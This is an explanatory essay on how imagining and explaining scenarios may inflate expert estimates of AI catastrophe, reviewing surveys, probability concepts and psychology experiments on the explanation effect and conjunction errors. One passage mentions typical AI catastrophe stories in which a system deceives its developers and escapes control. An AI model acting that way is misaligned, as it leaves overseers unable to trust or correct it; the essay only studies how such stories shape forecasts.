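# How imagining and explaining scenarios affects expert probability estimates of AI catastrophe

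## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe and what it means to inflate one

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is the chance a person gives that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, drive humans extinct, or permanently take control of the future away from people. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public have given such estimates in surveys, forecasting tournaments and standing panels. Their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and people regularly cite them in arguments over AI policy.

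Psychologists have found, mostly in experiments with students and ordinary events, that people usually judge an outcome more likely after imagining it or explaining how it could happen. This is called the explanation effect. Specialists in AI risk have read, written and argued over many accounts of how AI could cause disaster, so the effect may have raised their estimates. They may also have learned something true from these accounts. Distinguishing the two influences requires careful definitions, because nobody knows the correct probability to compare the estimates with.

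### Why the estimates rest on judgment

AI catastrophe has no base rate. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have crashed, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the comparisons people have proposed instead (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths). It argues that none of them bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they would then lose control of it. Theory can sometimes substitute for a base rate. Nobody has observed an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the process is purely physical. Progress in AI depends on researchers, companies and governments,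 and no one has a comparable model of how they will act.

Statisticians routinely use expert elicitation to obtain probabilities from specialists when data are too scarce to supply them. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to know the chance that its new security system will fail. Data would arrive only with a break-in, after which the company would probably change the system, so the experts have to reason from other sites that are only loosely similar. Experts are known to give too much probability to events that come easily to mind and to stay close to the first figure mentioned. If an expert has a record of past estimates whose true values are now known, analysts can model the expert's habitual error and correct for it. Falconer and colleagues point out that this correction is impossible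 without such a record.

The essay concludes that the resulting numbers are guesses and far too unreliable to be useful for policy. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They accept much of the premise but draw a milder conclusion. In their view, educated guesses are unreliable, but everyone has to work with them, and people who know the technology are among the best placed to make them. This dispute matters less for the question of inflation, because even a guess can change for good or bad reasons.

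### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" refers to very different events in different surveys. Besides the survey by Grace and colleagues, three projects are most relevant here. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (forecasters with an accurate record on short-range questions). Hadshar describes it in a post written with the institute. The institute also runs a standing panel, whose answers from May and June 2026 appear in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously in three rounds for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, according to MIT Sloan.

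| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or disempowerment | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |
| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | Extinction | Extinction, or a human population below 5,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Catastrophe | Within five years, over a tenth of those living when the period began are dead |
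| MIT | Catastrophic outcome | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy |

An event that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe under MIT's definition, but the institute's threshold is about 400 times higher. A future in which eight billion people live under the permanent control of machines fits the wording of Grace and colleagues but neither of the tournament's definitions. The tournament's definition of extinction is also strict, since only about 5,000 people out of eight billion could survive. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of work on existential hazards, finds that definitions vary in the wider literature too. Some studies assess extinction, others assess the collapse of civilisation, and some don't specify a severity. One person could therefore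 answer 12% to one question and 1% to another without changing their mind, so a gap between two surveys is not evidence of inflation unless their definitions match.

### Reading the numbers

A probability expresses how strongly a person expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Falconer and colleagues describe a way to measure it using a wheel with a grey sector. The expert chooses between two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the wheel stops on grey and one that wins if the event happens. The interviewer adjusts the sector until the expert has no preference. If grey then covers a tenth of the wheel, the expert's probability is 10%. For human extinction, the wheel is only a thought experiment, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. Odds express the same belief as the chance that the event happens relative to the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1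 to 1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought rapid and slow progress were equally likely and the only possibilities, would have an overall estimate of 6%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would overstate that person's estimate by two-thirds.

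Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of a hundred events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about ten happen. Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. A person who gives 3% to extinction by 2050 and 2% to extinction by 2100 is incoherent, because the longer period contains the shorter one. Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails.

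A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 46% to 48% are both two percentage points and add the same expected loss, but they can affect a decision very differently. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government thinks it worth the cost only if it removes at least 0.2 percentage points. The measure removes 0.1 points at 1% and 0.3 points at 3%, so the government should reject it at the lower estimate and adopt it at the higher one. At 46% and 48%, it removes 4.6 and 4.8 points, so the government should adopt it in either case.

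The odds show how much evidence each change in an estimate requires. Going from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, so it requires evidence about three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Going from 46% to 48% requires evidence only about 1.08 times as likely. A story that moves someone from 1% to 3% has therefore had a large effect, even though the change is only two percentage points.

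Many expert answers are in the low range where this matters; the median answer to Grace and colleagues' main extinction question was 5%. Policy thresholds can be only slightly higher. MIT notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. For much smaller risks, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris with the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger, which is a thousand times greater.

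### Where a story can enter an estimate

The question can include part of a scenario. Members of the 2026 panel gave their 10% estimate after reading a description of rapid progress in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Other questions include a cause of the catastrophe or an assumption that nobody intervenes.

Experts also explain scenarios when they discuss their forecasts with each other. Teams in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments and wrote up their reasons, and the mechanisms Hadshar lists from those write-ups include nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Some teams gave reasons to doubt such a disaster, arguing that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential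 risk* that four months of these exchanges did not change either camp's estimates much.

Experts also read scenarios, and some write them, often years before anyone asks them for a probability estimate. This third route is the hardest to study because survey designers can vary the wording of a question but can't control what respondents have read over the past decade.

### Inflation, bias and learning

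An estimate is inflated when imagining or explaining a scenario has raised it by more than the information in the scenario justifies. This doesn't depend on how large the estimate is. One expert's estimate of 2% may have been inflated from 0.5%, while another's estimate of 30% may not have been affected by scenarios at all.

The essay suggests three other possible causes of high estimates, none of which requires anyone to imagine a scenario: people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers; a high estimate can signal commitment in parts of the AI safety community; and one common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who gave zero probability to something that then happens, which rewards leaning towards the top of one's range. The essay has not measured whether any of these raises estimates.

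An expert might know of two routes to catastrophe that cannot both occur and give each 1%, for a total of 2%. She then reads a scenario about an attack on supply chains, a route she had overlooked. If she decides that this separate route also deserves 1%, her total should rise to 3%, and the scenario has corrected an estimate that was too low. The rise should be smaller if her 2% already included an allowance for routes she had not thought of. A colleague who had already counted all three routes and estimated 3% reads the same scenario. His estimate rises to 5% because he finds the scenario gripping, and this increase is bias because he learned nothing new. In real cases the two effects are seldom so easy to separate, since even a scenario about a familiar route may include a new detail about how hard some step would be, which can justify raising or lowering the estimate.

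Morris writes that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, then give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Reading a single scenario could therefore correct a mistaken estimate of zero but also push the estimate well above the right value.

A Harvard event in March 2026 illustrates how hard it is to separate the two afterwards. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience for its probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after a session on Soares's co-authored book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, responded to Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously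 heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Learning would produce that pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn. The explanation effect might also produce it, if the experts had imagined such scenarios long before and the newcomers had not. Kestin and Soares interpret the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive story could raise confidence even if it was uninformative. They also acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk.

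### Three tests

Researchers can test whether a story changes experts' estimates by randomly assigning some of them to read it. The two groups then differ systematically only in the story, so a gap between their estimates too large to be explained by chance must come from it. Large surveys already use a similar method to vary question wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the survey of AI researchers, explains that respondents were randomly assigned the questions they received. This design can show that a story changed the estimates, but to show that the change was a mistake, researchers also need either a story that contains nothing new to its readers or a control group that receives the same facts without the narrative.

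Researchers can detect some errors without a comparison group by checking whether a person's estimates follow the rules of probability. Extinction through loss of control over AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction in any way. If a person gives 10% to the narrow event and 5% to the broad one, at least one number is wrong, but the rules are not enough to tell which. The detailed description may have inflated the 10%, or the person may have overlooked something when answering the broad question and would have given more than 5% after further thought.

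The remaining test is to compare forecasts with what happens. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had underestimated progress, which is a good reason not to assume that errors about AI are always overestimates. But people who did well on the short-range questions held no consistent view of the long-range risks, so the results are little help in choosing between high and low estimates of catastrophe.

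Waiting for outcomes is a weak way to test forecasts of rare events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Even fast feedback would not be enough. The essay imagines two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never answers below 1%. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster score higher. An expert who inflated a one-in-a-million risk to 1% could therefore keep an excellent track record for life.

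## What imagining or explaining an outcome does to its judged probability

The earliest clear demonstration of the explanation effect was a 1977 study by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz that used psychiatric case histories. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes how people read a patient's detailed clinical history and then wrote an explanation of why a particular event might have happened later in the patient's life. The event could be grim, such as suicide, or admirable, such as contributing to the Peace Corps, a US volunteer programme. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they still judged it more likely after explaining it.

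The experimenters chose which event each reader explained, and their choice gave no information about the patient. So if readers judge an event likelier after explaining it, whether it is a suicide or a good deed, at least part of the increase is inflation rather than learning. An individual reader may still have noticed something in the history, while writing the explanation, that a quick reading missed.

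### Elections, football, cable television and disease

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Because both groups imagined a winner, the gap between them combines the effect of imagining a Carter victory with the effect of imagining a Ford victory. If the two effects were equal in size, each accounts for only half the gap.

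In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a former champion college football team. Those who imagined the good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match.

In each of Carroll's experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This result is hard to square with earlier researchers' view that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because the explainer builds a causal chain leading to it.

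The football effect also did not show up in predictions of the team's season record. This is awkward because a team earns a bowl invitation mostly by winning games, so a student who had really become more optimistic about the team should have predicted more wins too. Imagining a triumphant season may bring the bowl game to mind as a scene, while students work out a win-loss record in some other way, such as going through the opponents. Or the bowl result may have been partly luck, since measuring two things gives two chances of finding a difference. If the first explanation is right, a story about AI could raise someone's estimate of the final disaster without changing their view of the steps that lead to it.

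Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) studied events in people's own lives rather than public events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In their best-known experiment, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to ask for a free week's trial, and eventually to subscribe, than homeowners who received an information packet (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2007, *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*).

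A common worry about this kind of research is that participants say what they guess the experimenter hopes to hear. That probably doesn't explain the cable result, since few people would take out a subscription just to be polite. But the result is less relevant to forecasting than it looks, because a homeowner who pictures a pleasant evening in front of the television may simply come to want cable more, and she decides whether to subscribe. Someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't come to want one by imagining it, and can't simply choose whether it happens.

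Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of their 1985 paper) studied events that people struggle or fail to imagine. People who imagined having a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch it than people who only read the description. When the disease was hard to picture, trying to imagine it made it seem less likely.

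This result deserves more attention in arguments about AI risk. Someone who tries and fails to picture how a computer program could kill billions of people may lower their estimate, while a more imaginative reader may raise theirs because they can picture it. These may be equally poor reasons, because how easily someone can imagine an outcome depends partly on their background and patience.

In 1995, Hirt and Markman listed explanation effects found for elections, sporting events, theories about society, and people's predictions of their own success at anagrams. They also cited an experiment by Anderson in which people who had explained a social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

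### Why the estimate rises

Psychologists most often explain the effect by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. The habit usually works because common things tend to be easy to recall. On this account, a student in Carroll's first experiment who had imagined a Carter victory would, when asked who will win, recall images of that victory and reasons for it more easily than reasons for a Ford victory. The student would take that ease as a sign that Carter was ahead, without allowing for the exercise that produced it.

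People can't recall examples of an event that has never happened. Instead, they judge its probability by how easily they can construct a scenario that leads to it, a habit called the simulation heuristic. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text about intelligence analysts, describes this in forecasts of events that seem to have no precedent. If analysts can't think of a reasonable scenario, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely. If they can easily think of several, or one is particularly compelling, they consider it probable. The text gives the example of US policymakers early in the Vietnam War, who had to imagine what would happen if they committed troops or held them back. This example is historical, not experimental, but the policymakers' task was closer to estimating AI risk than predicting a football season is.

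"Ease" could mean how much a person recalls or how effortless the recall feels. *The availability heuristic revisited* separated the two in a study of 28 undergraduates who estimated how frequent something was. Those who believed that an irrelevant feature of the setting was helping them remember gave the lowest estimates, and those who believed it was hindering them gave the highest. The first group apparently attributed the ease to the setting and discounted it, while the second gave it more weight because they thought they were remembering well despite the setting. The feeling of ease therefore affects estimates separately from the amount recalled, and people can discount it when they suspect it has an irrelevant cause. The study did not test whether AI researchers ever suspect this of the scenarios they know well.

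Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and offered a different account. To explain how Carter could win, a student has to assume temporarily that he does. His victory becomes the focal hypothesis, the one outcome under consideration, and she checks how well it fits what she knows. While she holds the assumption, she interprets ambiguous facts as support, searches for more support, and never considers a Ford victory as carefully. When she drops the assumption, the facts still seem to fit a Carter victory well, so she judges it highly probable. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

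Carroll's comparison of imagining with explaining can't distinguish between these accounts, because both exercises make the outcome easier to think of and both require the student to treat it as true. The result for the hard-to-picture disease can't distinguish between them either, because a person who assumes she has caught the disease and finds that this fits badly with what she knows about her body should also lower her estimate. Hirt and Markman point out that, under both accounts, evidence for the explained outcome ends up more accessible than evidence for its rivals.

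In the availability account, the evidence keeps its meaning and some of it becomes easier to retrieve, whereas in Koehler's account, people interpret the same evidence differently because they have an outcome in mind. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) tested something close to Koehler's account with word associations in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*. They told 30 Hebrew-speaking undergraduates about a task in which people see a word and say the first word that comes to mind. The students then saw 45 word pairs and estimated, for each, what percentage of people would answer the first word with the second. Norms collected earlier gave the true percentages.

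On average, 9.4% of people actually answered the first word with the second, but the students' average estimate was 49.6%. Every student overestimated, and the group's average estimate was too high for every pair, though nobody had asked them to imagine or explain anything. Koriat and colleagues think that the second word changes how a person sees the first. In English, for example, few people who hear "book" would say "leaf", but anyone who sees the two together remembers that books have leaves, and the answer begins to look natural. The inflation persisted across seven experiments despite attempts to make people think about alternative answers. These results favour Koehler's account, at least when someone else names the outcome, as every survey question does.

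A third explanation comes from research on memory. People who imagine an event may later forget where the thought came from and mistake it for something they saw, did or learned. The risk is greatest when the imagined event resembles a real memory in its detail and setting. A forecaster might remember a route to catastrophe but forget that it came from a novel. If this explains the effect, people whose beliefs change should also make such memory errors.

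Thomas and colleagues looked for both. In their first experiment, 48 students reported how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in an average week. Some later imagined replacing those drinks with something else, in two sessions a week apart, while the others imagined replacing cigarettes. Two weeks after the last session, the average number of soft drinks reported had fallen from 9.0 a week to 4.9 in the soft-drink group and from 8.5 to 8.0 in the cigarette group. The soft-drink group also misremembered its original answer as 6.2.

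The results so far fit confusion about sources. In the second experiment, however, some students only read a scenario tailored to them, without imagining it. Their reported drinking fell from 10.0 to 7.0, yet they remembered their original answer almost perfectly, at 10.2. Beliefs about oneself can therefore change while memory stays intact. The students may have actually drunk less, which would make the new reports accurate, and a report of one's habits is not a forecast. Still, confusion about sources seems to accompany the effect sometimes but not to be its general cause. Carroll's students could hardly have mistaken an imagined election result for a real one, because the election had not yet taken place.

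### Imagining the same thing again

Two experiments from the same Harvard laboratory show that imagining an event again does not always raise its judged probability, even though the event becomes easier to imagine each time. Ease of imagining therefore cannot by itself explain why estimates rise.

In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students listed people, places and objects from their own lives. For each random combination of these, they spent 12.5 seconds imagining an encounter that could happen in the next five years. They were told whether to make it pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The next day they imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, then rated each one. *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used nearly the same procedure, but the students imagined how events they remembered could have gone differently. Both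 experiments used scales from 1 to 5.

| What students imagined | Ease, once | Ease, four times | Plausibility, once | Plausibility, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant future event | 3.04 | 4.02 | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant future event | 3.04 | 3.98 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral future event | 3.04 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Better version of a past event | 3.52 | 3.96 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Worse version of a past event | 3.68 | 4.08 | 3.02 | 2.86 |
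| Neutral change to a past event | 3.29 | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Ease rose in every row of the table. Plausibility rose reliably only for the pleasant and unpleasant future events, and it fell across the alternatives to past events. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an imagined alternative with their memory of what happened. With each repetition they notice more differences, so the alternative seems more far-fetched. They have no such memory to compare a future event with. Koehler's account would also predict difficulty with the past alternatives, since it is hard to treat something as true while remembering that it didn't happen.

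The results for emotional events matter more for catastrophe. After one imagining, the students rated unpleasant events as less plausible than neutral ones. Half of the students, asked afterwards about their next five years, likewise expected fewer of their daily experiences to be negative (18%) than neutral (44%). After four imaginings, the difference in plausibility had disappeared, so repetition seems to have erased a distinction that the students themselves considered correct. Increases in plausibility also correlated somewhat more strongly with increases in emotional arousal (0.59) than with increases in ease (0.42) or detail (0.38). With only 30 people, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance, and Szpunar and Schacter warn that correlations can't show which of the three made the events seem more plausible.

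The later paper *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) explains much of this by how much people already know. In the first of its two experiments, 32 young adults picked activities from a list of everyday ones, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Each picked five that fitted their plans for the next month (plausible events) and five that did not (implausible events). They imagined each event three times and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed it would happen. The events became more detailed and came to mind faster, but belief didn't change. For the plausible events, the data were about 11 times more likely if repetition had no effect on belief than if it had one. For the implausible events, they were about 7 times more likely.

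In the second experiment, 69 people imagined five events they were sure would happen and five they were unsure about. Their belief in the sure events did not change. For the unsure events, the odds of ticking a higher number on the belief scale were 34% greater at the second imagining and 75% greater at the third, which doesn't mean that people thought the events 75% more likely. Repetition no longer predicted belief once Garcia Jimenez and colleagues accounted for either how easy the events had become to imagine or how detailed the imagined events were.

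The availability account therefore seems right about events people know little about. They treat the ease of imagining such an event as evidence that it is probable, but mostly ignore ease when their own knowledge already answers the question. Koehler's account better explains why naming an outcome is enough to raise its judged probability, and why people think so little about rival outcomes. Both processes could operate in the same person, and the experiments give no reason to expect that only one account is right.

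### How solid the evidence is

Psychologists have often tested the idea behind the original experiments but have seldom repeated the experiments themselves. Koriat and colleagues in 2006, Thomas and colleagues in 2007, and Szpunar and Schacter in 2013 all support the general claim largely by citing overlapping sets of studies published between 1978 and 1985. There seems to be no large direct replication of Ross or Carroll and no meta-analysis pooling the results for forecasts, either of which would show how big the effect is.

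The early samples were small for the conclusions people now draw from them. If Carroll divided the 97 students evenly between the candidates, each group had about 48. That comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little under 0.6 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect in this kind of research, and would usually miss a difference half as large. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to reach significance. Carroll could also have missed a modest extra effect of explaining, which weakens the finding that explaining adds nothing to imagining.

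Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related effect called imagination inflation, in which people who imagine a childhood event often become more confident that it really happened. A systematic review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, found 17 valid tests, 11 of which showed a statistically significant effect. The direction was the same in the great majority of cases, although only a minority of participants changed their ratings. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (2025) found the effect again, with an average score of 0.74 for imagined events and 0.18 for others. It is a registered report, so the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

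That is decent evidence that imagining something can make it more believable. But it concerns the past, and confusion about the source of a memory is a much more natural explanation for beliefs about the past than for forecasts.

The effect on forecasts is probably real. Different laboratories have found it over several decades, in studies of elections, case histories, diseases and personal plans, and in behaviour as well as ratings. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues found it under some conditions and not others, as they had predicted, which is more convincing than another positive result would have been. The size of the effect is much less certain, so we can't correct an expert's estimate by subtracting a figure from an experiment of the 1970s or 1980s.

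### From even chances to rare events

Carroll's students were forecasting a contest between two main candidates, where a sensible estimate is near the middle of the scale. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are at 5% or below, and it isn't obvious how a result from one range would apply to the other.

Suppose that imagining an outcome raises an estimate from 50% to 60%, which adds ten percentage points and multiplies the odds by 1.5. Adding ten points to an estimate of 1% would make it 11%, while multiplying its odds by 1.5 would make it only about 1.5%. The first change would seriously mislead anyone using the estimate, but the second would be small compared with the usual disagreement between experts. We can't tell from the founding experiments which is closer to the truth.

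The measurements make the problem worse because they can miss changes in small probabilities. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility instead of likelihood because they feared that people would give all unusual events answers near zero, which would hide any differences. A rating scale can also hide differences at its lower end. In the experiment with bike rides and museums, a person whose belief in an implausible event rose tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, might well have ticked 1 both times. The finding that repetition does not change how people judge implausible events is therefore weaker evidence about small probabilities than it looks.

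The word-association experiment used percentages, and some of its outcomes were rare. Koriat and colleagues reported how far the predictions exceeded the truth for three kinds of word pair, which gives these averages:

| Link between the words | People who really give the answer | Students' average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None in the norms | 0% | 8.4% |
| Weak | 4.4% | 62.1% |
| Strong | 23.9% | 78.5% |

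The students' odds were about 12 times too high for the strong pairs and about 36 times too high for the weak pairs. The worst errors in the experiment came from answers that almost nobody gives but that make sense once someone mentions them. This is worrying because extinction caused by AI also makes sense to many people once someone mentions it.

There is no good reason, however, to expect errors that large in AI surveys. The students may have judged how well the words went together and written that down as a percentage, an easy mistake with word pairs. They were also estimating how many people do something rather than the chance of a single event. But the finding that overestimation did not shrink in proportion to the true figure does carry over.

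People also give a small probability more weight when they can think of examples. In two experiments, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* tested how seriously mock jurors took a defendant's claim that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. They took it more seriously when the description of the match statistic made it easy to imagine other people whose DNA would also match, even though some of the changes in description should have made no difference to a careful reasoner. The jurors were given the statistic and only had to decide how seriously to take it, whereas an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability also has to estimate that number.

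Research on the truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly, gives another reason to doubt that prior knowledge protects people. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues review this research as background to their own work. Early evidence suggested that repetition only affected statements people were unsure about, but later experiments found the effect at every level of plausibility. After enough repetition, even "The earth is a perfect square" seemed slightly less false, though people still rejected it. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues suggest that people think harder about their own plans than about general facts, which would explain why their participants resisted. If so, it is unclear whether people who work on AI catastrophe would resist in the same way, because the subject matters a great deal to them but they can't check it against their own plans for the next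 month.

A low probability estimate doesn't always reflect a firm belief. One researcher may give AI catastrophe 3% because she finds nothing that clearly supports it or rules it out, while another may give it 0.01% because he thinks he knows why it can't happen. The bike-ride experiments suggest that repeated scenarios would change the first researcher's estimate more than the second's. This extrapolates from everyday plans, but it would be easy to test by asking experts how settled their views are before giving them scenarios to read.

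A catastrophe estimate can change after someone reads a scenario for reasons other than imagining it, such as having seen a number first. Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes surveys about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which more than 2,000 people answered between 1985 and 1987. Before estimating the chance of war, some people said whether it was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. A comparison group gave only an estimate. Compared with that group, people who saw the low figure gave lower estimates and people who saw a high figure gave higher ones. The effect did not seem to depend on how much people knew or cared about nuclear issues.

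Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can occur without a story. It also affects professionals. In another experiment Plous recounts, estate agents toured a house and received information packets that differed only in the listing price. The listing price shifted their valuations by more than $10,000, but only one agent in ten named it among their main considerations. AI scenarios often include dates and probabilities, so a control group that gets the facts without the narrative would need to see those figures too.

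Imagining an outcome can also improve estimates of its risk. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research from 2021 in which pairing facts with imagined consequences made people's perception of pandemic risks more accurate. That result depends on the facts. During a pandemic, health data can provide a figure for the chance of infection, and imagining the consequences can help someone take that figure seriously. A scenario about AI has no such figure to correct the reader's estimate.

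The experiments also involve much less exposure to scenarios than AI specialists have had. The longest delay is a few weeks, and no event is repeated more than five times, counting the day before the ratings. Specialists have gone over the same few scenarios for years. The effect on their estimates may have faded, or it may have built up and then levelled off. If it has levelled off, giving them one more scenario and finding no change would not show that their estimates are free of the effect, because the increase would have happened long before the experiment.

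## Why adding detail makes a scenario seem more likely

Most AI scenarios describe both an outcome and the steps that lead to it, such as how a company builds a particular system, how the system deceives its developers, and why nobody stops it. Each step can make the story easier to believe, but adding a step can't make the story more probable, because every step has to happen for the story to come true. People make what psychologists call a conjunction error when they judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it.

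Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, because P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a major power cut in a city next winter. If the forecaster gives 6% to a power cut caused by a snowstorm, that leaves 4% for all other causes. The snowstorm version can't exceed 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the forecaster rules out every other cause.

The multiplication rule gives the same result. Since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), each new detail multiplies the story's probability by a number that is at most 1. This holds however closely the details are connected, so even a detail that explains everything else in the story can't make the story more probable.

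### Forecasters, students and physicians

Professional forecasters make conjunction errors too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 Canadian undergraduates answered one about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

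| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood somewhere in North America: 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes the flood: 3.1% |

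The forecasters' estimate for the diplomatic break was more than three times as high when the question included an invasion. Everyone chose from nine categories ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, so the results include the small probabilities that most of the experiments on imagining left out.

No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. But the two groups came from the same congress and should have held similar beliefs on average, so at least one of the averages must be wrong, though it isn't obvious which. Forecasters asked only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and might have given a higher figure if reminded of it. If so, 0.47% could be a reasonable estimate for the longer story, and 0.14% would be too low. For example, if half the chance of a break came from an invasion, 0.47% for the longer story would imply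 0.94% for a break of any kind, nearly seven times the other group's estimate. A third group, reminded of Poland and then asked about the break alone, would have helped to show which average was wrong.

Physicians also made this error despite their expertise, even when they saw both options on the same list. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. In one case the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed another 24 physicians their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they didn't defend their answers.

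### What a cause adds

The link between cause and effect seems to matter more than the amount of detail. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F, whom a health survey had picked at random. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was someone else, Mr G. Mr G was just as likely to be over 55 as Mr F, but his age could not explain Mr F's heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

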